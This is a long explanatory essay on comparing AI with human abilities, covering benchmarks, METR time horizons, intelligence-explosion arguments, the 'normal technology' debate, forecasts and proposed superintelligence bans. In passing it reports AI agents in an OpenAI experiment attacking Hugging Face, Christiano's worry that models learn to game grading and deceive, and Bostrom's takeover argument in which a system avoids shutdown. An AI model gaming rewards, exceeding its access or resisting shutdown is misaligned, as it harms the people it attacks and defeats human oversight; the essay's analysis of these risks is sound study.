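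Hendrycks and his colleagues scored only these two models, and both are now well behind the best. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning because it failed to work out hidden rules in puzzles and a card-sorting game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require a similar skill, so newer models would probably earn at least some of those points. Memory is harder to judge, because the software around a model can now supply a kind of memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

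Giving an AI system a very long input is an expensive substitute for memory and may not be enough for a project that lasts weeks. But people also work around poor memory. A forgetful manager with a good notebook may run a department better than a colleague who relies on memory. Whether the notebook should count depends on whether the aim is to test the manager or to plan the department's work.

Combining the ten scores into one total causes further problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed even if it could not retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a plain average, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, both models would get zero. Dropping memory storage and speed from the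 list would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 67.5%. Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

However, GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so different weights could change the size of the gap between them but could not put GPT-4 ahead.

It is less clear how people would score. A score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but the sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Most graduates would probably miss at least one of these. According to the paper, 100% means mastery across all the areas, which is more than most people with a college degree have.

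*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a strength of this approach. Psychologists drew up the list of abilities before anyone knew which ones machines would be good at, so a company can't declare success by leaving out the areas where its model does badly. But the definition doesn't settle whether performing when prompted is enough.

### Adding people to the Epoch index

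Different tests are hard for people and for models. Most people get nearly everything right on the original ARC-AGI grid puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done poorly on the puzzles and well on the questions. If the same quality produced both groups' answers, roughly the same tests should be hard for both.

A single number cannot represent people doing better than a model on one benchmark and worse on another. Under the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, whichever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark, so one of those two results would contradict the equation.

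Researchers ran into this problem in 2026 when they added nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts, to a rebuilt version of the index. To fit everyone on one scale, they first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed most of the evidence against a single scale. When they put those benchmarks back, they gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and the new version was far better at predicting scores it hadn't been fitted to.

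They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. These were the results at the end of August 2026:

| Ability | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every tier, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | about level with a skilled generalist |
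| Older question-answering tests | unknown, because nobody had run them on the best models |

AI models outscore human experts in science partly because their knowledge is broader. On one test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But no chemist has read the whole field, and recalling chemistry isn't the same as doing research.

The data are strong evidence against a single scale for people and machines, but the evidence for exactly four abilities is weak. The researchers had only about 6% of the possible scores, or roughly six for each test-taker, and these alone were not enough to determine one solution. They had to assume that new models usually improve on older ones from the same family, and that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at every skill. The second assumption builds something close to a single ranking of people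 into the model. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs produced a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

### Human working time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them in human working time. Software engineers attempt a set of tasks against the clock, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. In its simplest form, METR's method fits this curve to each model's results:

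log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

Here p is the model's chance of success, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates. The model's time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%. If a is 3.6 and b is 0.6, the horizon in minutes is 2^(3.6 ÷ 0.6), or 64. The same model would succeed 35% of the time on tasks twice that long and 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 minutes.

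A horizon of 64 minutes doesn't mean that the model works for 64 minutes, because the calculation doesn't include the time the model takes. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in 64 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

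Hours have an advantage over benchmark points because two hours is exactly twice one hour, but equal units of time needn't be equal units of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same objection applies to benchmark scores in general, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues.

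The human times are also uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR couldn't get a usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were few very long tasks.

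*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated how much such errors matter. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the growth rate is more reliable than any particular horizon. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which the available data couldn't rule out.

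Human time works as a unit only where it predicts how difficult a task is for AI. It does for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite research showing that it predicts poorly for understanding videos and for a broad range of paid work. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

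The horizon also depends on the tasks chosen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons at 80% success that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements, which cover a defined set of tasks. But it also means that "27 hours" can't be taken as a fact about a model's work in general.

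### Is the comparison impossible?

Reddy (2025) goes much further in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* and argues that theories of human ability can't apply to language models at all. Reddy tested models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on questions based on the hierarchy of abilities that grew out of Cattell's and Carroll's work. Each answer got two scores, one for whether it matched the expected answer exactly and one from a language model that judged whether it contained the right idea.

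On questions about quantities, the judge gave an average of 0.71 and exact matching gave 0.26, probably because the models wrote a sentence where the answer key had a number. A tester could fix this scoring problem by asking for the answer alone.

The results for general knowledge make no sense, because every model matched the expected answers exactly 100% of the time but the judge gave an average score of only 0.37. An answer identical to the expected one can't be missing the right idea. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern. A model asked for the capital of France replies with a sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match but satisfies the judge. The paper's abstract also describes exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as both approaching zero and perfect. The most likely cause is a mistake in the scoring program.

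Reddy instead treats the perfect scores as evidence against measuring machines this way, and puts the odds of eight models all getting 50 questions right at about one in 10^120. That figure assumes that each answer was a coin flip. The same assumption would make it just as unlikely that eight geography teachers all know 50 capital cities. The IQ scores are no more reliable, since one method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a 121 and another gave it an 81.

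The paper also presents a theorem about the general factor in language models. It states that this factor depends on patterns in the training data, the model's architecture, the wording of prompts and how the model splits up text, and that none of these has anything in common with human g. Reddy gives no proof, and the conclusion follows only from how Reddy defined the factor. That definition is doubtful because people's test scores also depend on what they have learned.

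Another proposition is that one mind can't fully evaluate another that works on different principles, because it can understand the other only through its own concepts. That may be true if "fully" evaluating a mind means knowing everything about it, but measurement requires much less. For example, biologists can measure how small an insect a bat can detect by echolocation, even though they can't echolocate themselves.

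Reddy could still be right that some human tests measure something else in machines, as the list of nonsense words does, but testers have to show this for each test. A proof that no comparison is possible would also rule out saying that a calculator does arithmetic faster than a person.

### What "human-level" can mean

"Human-level" has a clear meaning when someone specifies the task, the people and the conditions. The choice of people alone can change the result. On a test of graduate-level science, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts scored 81%, and the best model in the 2026 extension of the Epoch index scored 95%. A model that scored 50% would have been far above most people and far below the experts. The result can also depend on whether the model may use saved notes and whether the person may use a search engine. Once these details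 are specified, the comparison can be quite firm. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

A system can also be called "human-level" for its whole profile, if it matches a specified group of people in every ability on a list drawn up beforehand. This standard doesn't require anyone to weight the abilities or assume a common quality behind them. It is very demanding, because a system with one serious gap fails. A system that scored 90% on Hendrycks's list but had no long-term memory would not be human-level in this sense.

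"Human-level" can't refer to a single point after which a machine can do whatever people can. A machine with a human-level total score also lacks a person's usual mix of strengths. Someone who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation too, but an employer would have to check whether a machine can do both.

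## Does greater intelligence bring greater power and danger?

Most arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous go back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful as well as worried, and wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

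Good's definition describes a machine that beats everyone at every mental activity. One could check this activity by activity, without treating intelligence as a single quality. The explosion requires more, because endless improvement can still add up to very little. If each machine improved on the last by half as much as before, the gains would be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never exceed 2. To rule that out, one has to compare the sizes of the gains, and a ranking shows only which machine is better, not by how much.

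Six years earlier, Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) had described a process that required only a machine good enough at designing machines. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. A machine could start this process even if it were very bad at conversation, but Good assumed that its successors would be good at everything.

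### Bostrom's version

Bostrom turned the explosion into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next. He then explains why this would be dangerous.

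| Step | Does it need intelligence to be one quantity? |
|---|---|
| An AI that does most of the work of improving itself gains intelligence very quickly | Yes, and the sizes of the gaps must be meaningful |
| The leading system gets far enough ahead to dominate the world | No, but it needs abilities that bring control |
| A very capable system could have almost any goal | No |
| Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off | No, but the system must be able to plan |
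| A system that didn't care about people would therefore take control from them | No, if the earlier steps hold |

The first step has the same problem with units as Altman's formula. Intelligence that doubles every year grows explosively, but the same history measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale is steady growth of one unit a year.

Counting research instead of intelligence can repair this step. Suppose AI systems do all the research on better AI software, and take 12 months to double the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do. They then work twice as fast. If every doubling requires the same amount of work, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and the whole endless series would fit into 24 months, though in practice something physical would stop it. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If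 each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

To use the repaired version, we don't need a theory of what intelligence is, but we do need to find out how fast the work gets harder. This version also assumes that the AI can do all of the work. If a tenth of the original research time goes to something the AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

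For the second step, Bostrom listed six relevant abilities: improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He thought a system good enough at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the other five. One skill could lead to the others in this way even if nothing like g connects them.

### Splitting intelligence into capability and power

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that rejects most of this. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object to the familiar drawing of mice, chimpanzees and people on one scale, because intelligence isn't well defined across species and nobody can measure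 it in one dimension. They also think people should worry about power rather than intelligence.

Human history gives Narayanan and Kapoor good reason to doubt that greater intelligence brings greater power. People's brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, but their power has grown enormously through farming, writing, engines and governments. If tools and institutions account for most of that growth, a better brain isn't the obvious route to more power. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that because people can use AI as another tool, AI isn't more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI.

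*AGI is not a milestone*, their follow-up essay on AI Snake Oil, applies the distinction between capability and power to a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei starts with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. He then lists actions such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which depend on what people allow the system to do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe capability as a property of the system and power as a result of how people design its surroundings. For example, an AI couldn't do a medical researcher's job if nobody let it run trials on patients, however well it understood medicine.

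This distinction is useful, though less clear than they suggest. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it, so even capability comes partly from a system's surroundings. A more serious problem is that some capabilities are ways of getting power. For example, a program that is good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody decided to give it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, reached a similar view of power by a different argument. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter could avoid this conclusion, since their score averages over many environments and Stalin succeeded in one. But Patel is right that powerful people are seldom the best at abstract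 reasoning. He thinks they get power mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although Britain, which had many people like him, acquired an empire.

Patel's example of Britain also suggests how machines might gain power without any one of them resembling Stalin. He expects companies run by AI to beat other companies through ordinary capitalist competition. A reader who replied to him imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one model pursuing the same goals, with much less need to win anyone's trust. The copies would still need electricity, money and some way to act, all of which Patel's companies would have.

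### Snakes, shrews and chess players

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. The essay borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. Like intelligence, size isn't well defined. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and perhaps not by another. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person, however we classify the snake. Similarly, Alexander and his colleagues write, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

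The joke's point is fair. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, height, width, weight and volume, so it is bigger however we combine those measures. Similarly, a machine that beat people at virtually every mental task would be more intelligent however we combined the tasks, so "superintelligence" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. But the analogy works only at the extremes. Today's models are more like the snake, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. The risk arguments have to work for these models and whatever comes next, as well as for a machine that beats people at virtually everything.

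*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, criticizes the claim that people using AI will always be at least as intelligent as AI. The essay argues that this is true only by definition, since any improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the team. Chess shows how the person's role can shrink. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for years such teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. A person who always accepts the machine's move is still part of the team but has little control over the game.

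Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual. In a talk at the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divided the limits on human performance into three kinds. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, writers by the task itself, and medical researchers by a lack of knowledge that only experiments can supply. More computing power removes the first limit but does little about the other two, and he thinks most work isn't like chess.

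The two Princeton researchers made this testable by predicting that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple software, because much of what happens is due to chance. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be exactly at the human level. Experts in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, and later experts might have thought the same of the first "superforecasters", but better methods then surpassed them too.

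So far, professional forecasters and the best bots are about tied. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on the forecasting site Metaculus. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025 and already tiny by spring 2026. The tie could mean that the bots have reached the same ceiling as people, or that they are on their way to passing them. Two close results in a row fit a ceiling slightly better, but the next few rounds will be more informative.

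In some areas, there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online investigation, argues that even unlimited mental ability wouldn't give unlimited skill in the world, and uses predictions about the human brain as an example. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about twenty days. This partly supports Milton Mueller's charge that people mistake intelligence for omnipotence. But an opponent doesn't have to be omnipotent to be dangerous, and there is no general reason to expect these limits to be just above human performance.

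The other disagreement is about whether people will withhold power from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to avoid using poorly controlled systems for important work, because mistakes are expensive, and expect regulators to reinforce this caution. They point out that most software for predicting outcomes such as who will commit another crime still uses simple, decades-old statistical methods rather than modern AI. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. Consulting a chatbot gives it far less power than letting it run a hospital would, but the study suggests that institutions have less control over access than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

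### Bottlenecks, with AI doing the research

The two camps have since moved closer. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal at all if it arrived within ten years. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it to be developed in a laboratory, because they thought it would take a long period of trial and error in the real world.

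Both camps thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Astra already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Both also agreed that AI probably wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029, which now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for calm in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, and a new power station still needs a site and a permit. Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did start improving itself.

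By November 2026 they were giving that possibility more attention. With Rishi Bommasani, they set up a research organization called STABL. One of its four projects is to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organizations to change more slowly and so to determine how fast AI has effects. They criticize AI executives who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and safety campaigners who, in their view, share that belief and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay a cure, for example, they want to know whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

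This position is stronger than the original one because it depends less on what AI can't do. It could hold even if a machine beat people on every benchmark. It is weakest for capabilities that can take effect without any institution adopting them, and capabilities vary a good deal in how much they depend on adoption.

### The same dangers, one ability at a time

Good's 1959 argument requires only an AI that is extremely good at AI research. Such an AI wouldn't need to be better than people in general, or to have any quality in common with them. Adoption would also be quick, because the companies that build such systems would use them themselves. The AI Futures Project makes this point against the claim that new technology always spreads slowly.

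In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, dismisses AI self-improvement as a "trope" that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, because no machine could do AI research in the 1960s and some can now do parts of it. Newport's better objection is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that making language models larger won't be enough. It is still unclear whether AI can find the missing ideas itself. In the CRUX experiments, research agents did all their own engineering but still produced papers that experts rejected.

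Even if the research argument succeeds, it shows only that AI systems would become more capable, not what they would do or what they could get hold of. Conclusions about either depend on the systems having other abilities, and a pluralist can reasonably ask how an AI that does research would create them. A better training method might improve every skill at once, or the AI might still need new data for each skill, some of which it could collect only by dealing with people or running slow experiments.

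Hacking comes closest to turning capability directly into power. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames OpenAI, which by his account had removed restrictions and run the agents behind poor barriers while trying to get a high score on a hacking test. His explanation supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people chose the conditions the agents ran in, but it also counts against their expectation that companies will make such choices carefully. Newport concludes that the harm to fear is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

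The argument about hacking doesn't depend on any claim about general intelligence, because a narrow program would be enough. How much power hacking brings depends on what an intruder can reach and on the defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Breaking into a bank's computers doesn't guarantee keeping control of the bank after its staff notice. Alexander and his colleagues think ordinary security would fail against a superintelligence, as it fails against a determined national spy agency. But a spy agency has officers, money and a government behind it as well as skilled hackers, so the comparison assumes that the superintelligence already has considerable power.

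The word "superintelligence" obscures the biological danger, which is that AI could help a malicious person make a pathogen. A model that matched a competent specialist would be enough if it gave sustained help to anyone who asked. It wouldn't need to be better than the best biologists or have aims of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues more generally that the danger comes from the power the technology gives people and from lower barriers to making dangerous things (Nielsen, 2025). He thinks people who find rogue machines implausible have wrongly dismissed the danger altogether.

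*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biology the most concrete catastrophic risk and says that the best models already help significantly. The evidence on that is mixed. The best model outscores specialists on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. But in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks (Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Laboratory work requires manual skill, equipment and supplies as well as knowledge. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and its results are weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a current one.

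The two sides seem to mean different things by persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But people can change their opinion in a debate without acting against their own interests, so the study doesn't test the prediction. The essay also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are terrible, but they can't show whether a machine is more persuasive than a human manipulator.

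The argument from persuasion is therefore weaker than the others if it requires a machine that can talk anyone into anything, but stronger if it only requires a machine that talks with many people. Alexander and his colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. A system no more persuasive than a good salesman could have more influence than any salesman has had if it took part in that many conversations. That influence would come from its popularity, which is closer to Patel's idea of power than to Bostrom's.

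This restatement most weakens the argument that compares species. According to this argument, people dominate chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine will dominate people. The argument depends on ranking minds on a single scale and crediting the brain for what culture accumulated. However, this weakness is less reassuring than it seems, because a language model learns from the written record of an existing culture and doesn't need thousands of years for one to develop.

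Restating the arguments also makes it clear that a system can make silly mistakes and still be dangerous, though people often conclude otherwise. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at obvious tasks, and that neither these failures nor brilliance at one type of task shows how well a system will do at others. For example, a model that can't reliably book a flight might still be able to find a flaw in the airline's software.

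### What the forecasts assume

The forecasts of late 2026 differ partly because the forecasters disagree about how far skill in one field carries over to others. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group most closely associated with the idea of an intelligence explosion, first predicts when AI will automate coding. It calls this milestone the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group treats research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a separate and later stage, so it doesn't assume that an AI that excels at programming will automatically excel at science.

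The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A year earlier, in the joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, three of the group's members had put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035.

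The main evidence for the two forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is good evidence about AI research, but the second forecast needs much more, because "virtually all tasks" includes persuading juries and running companies. For both forecasts to come true so close together, AI researchers would have to produce those other skills within months, either because better methods improve all skills at once or because the AI can solve each problem separately very quickly.

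Even Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. He did so in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27. His median date for full automation is 2040. The two forecasts don't directly conflict, since automating all work takes robots, factories and willing customers as well as expert knowledge. In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett had argued that research jobs require so many different abilities that AI won't fully automate them until it can do most other jobs too. If they are right, automating AI research isn't a shortcut to other skills, because AI needs many of those skills to do the research.

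Patel shows that one can doubt the link between intelligence and power and still expect capabilities to grow very fast. Six months after writing about Stalin, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. He was generalizing from one field to the rest, and mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for work in management or diplomacy. The fast growth in METR's time horizons is also on tasks with checkable answers.

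Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, fears instead that training rewards models for scoring well, not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. His argument depends less on whether abilities share a common source than on whether a habit learned in one task spreads to others. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might cheat only on those tests, or it might deceive people whenever that is useful. To take over, it would also need enough skill and access to succeed, and three years is a short time to gain them.

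The next few years should help show which view is right. If the AI Futures Project is right, companies that no longer need human programmers should soon stop needing people to choose their experiments, and their models should improve quickly even in fields that nobody trained them for. A company that had laid off its programmers but was still competing to hire human research directors in 2029 would be good evidence for Erdil's view.

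## Which AI laws and policies assume a single level of intelligence

A law meant only for very advanced AI needs a way to identify it. Some drafters compare the machine with people across all fields. Others measure the computing power used to train it, or list the uses and dangers that worry them. The more a text depends on the single-quality view, the harder it would be to tell when its rule applies if the pluralists are right that a machine's skill in one field is a poor guide to its skill in another.

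### Bans on superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. The letter, which has no legal force, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the first signatories included people as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

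Taken literally, this definition is a count of tasks. A pluralist could apply it to a finished machine by comparing it with people on each task, and a machine that won almost every comparison would qualify however the tasks were weighted. But the letter's ban would cover development, so companies would need to know that a project was heading for superintelligence before it got there. If intelligence were a single quality, they could track progress with one score. Otherwise, a model might beat everybody at nine tasks in ten, and its scores on those tasks wouldn't show whether it would stay stuck on the rest for a month or a decade. A pluralist who wanted the same ban would have to base it on something regulators can observe earlier, such as particular abilities or a training method.

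Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that September. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work independently for long stretches toward broad goals, can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks", and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

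The bill's definition of superintelligence affects only the advice that the Department of Energy would give. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options, including nationalization, in case it "seems likely to arise". The bill's duties fall on anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers would have to join a testing program at the department and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. They couldn't release the system without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. If the senators gave up the view that intelligence is a single quality, they would have to rewrite only the instructions for the department's advice.

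Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This closely resembles the second of Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions, but it is enough by itself, and "a broad range" replaces "most domains". A system that couldn't act independently or alter itself would still be illegal if it matched human performance across enough domains or tasks.

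The change of wording makes the ban harder to apply. With a list of tasks, anyone can check whether a system matches people on most of them, but two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the range was broad. The summary also doesn't specify which people the machine has to match. The best models already outscore committees of experts on scientific knowledge, but on abstract puzzles they are probably somewhere between the average person and the experts. Whether a developer had broken the law could depend on which comparison a court chose. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

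Sanders and Casar also offer an alternative definition that doesn't depend on an overall level of intelligence. It covers systems able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. In principle, a system with a few unusually dangerous skills could meet it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. A pluralist could delete the first definition and keep the rest, except probably the word "precursor", which treats these traits as early signs of one thing.

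Neither bill has got far. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* listed no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill since the day they introduced it, when it was referred to a committee. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders was still calling for a ban in early December 2026, but both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

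### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for these rights, but they covered only what OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, using the definition in the company's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

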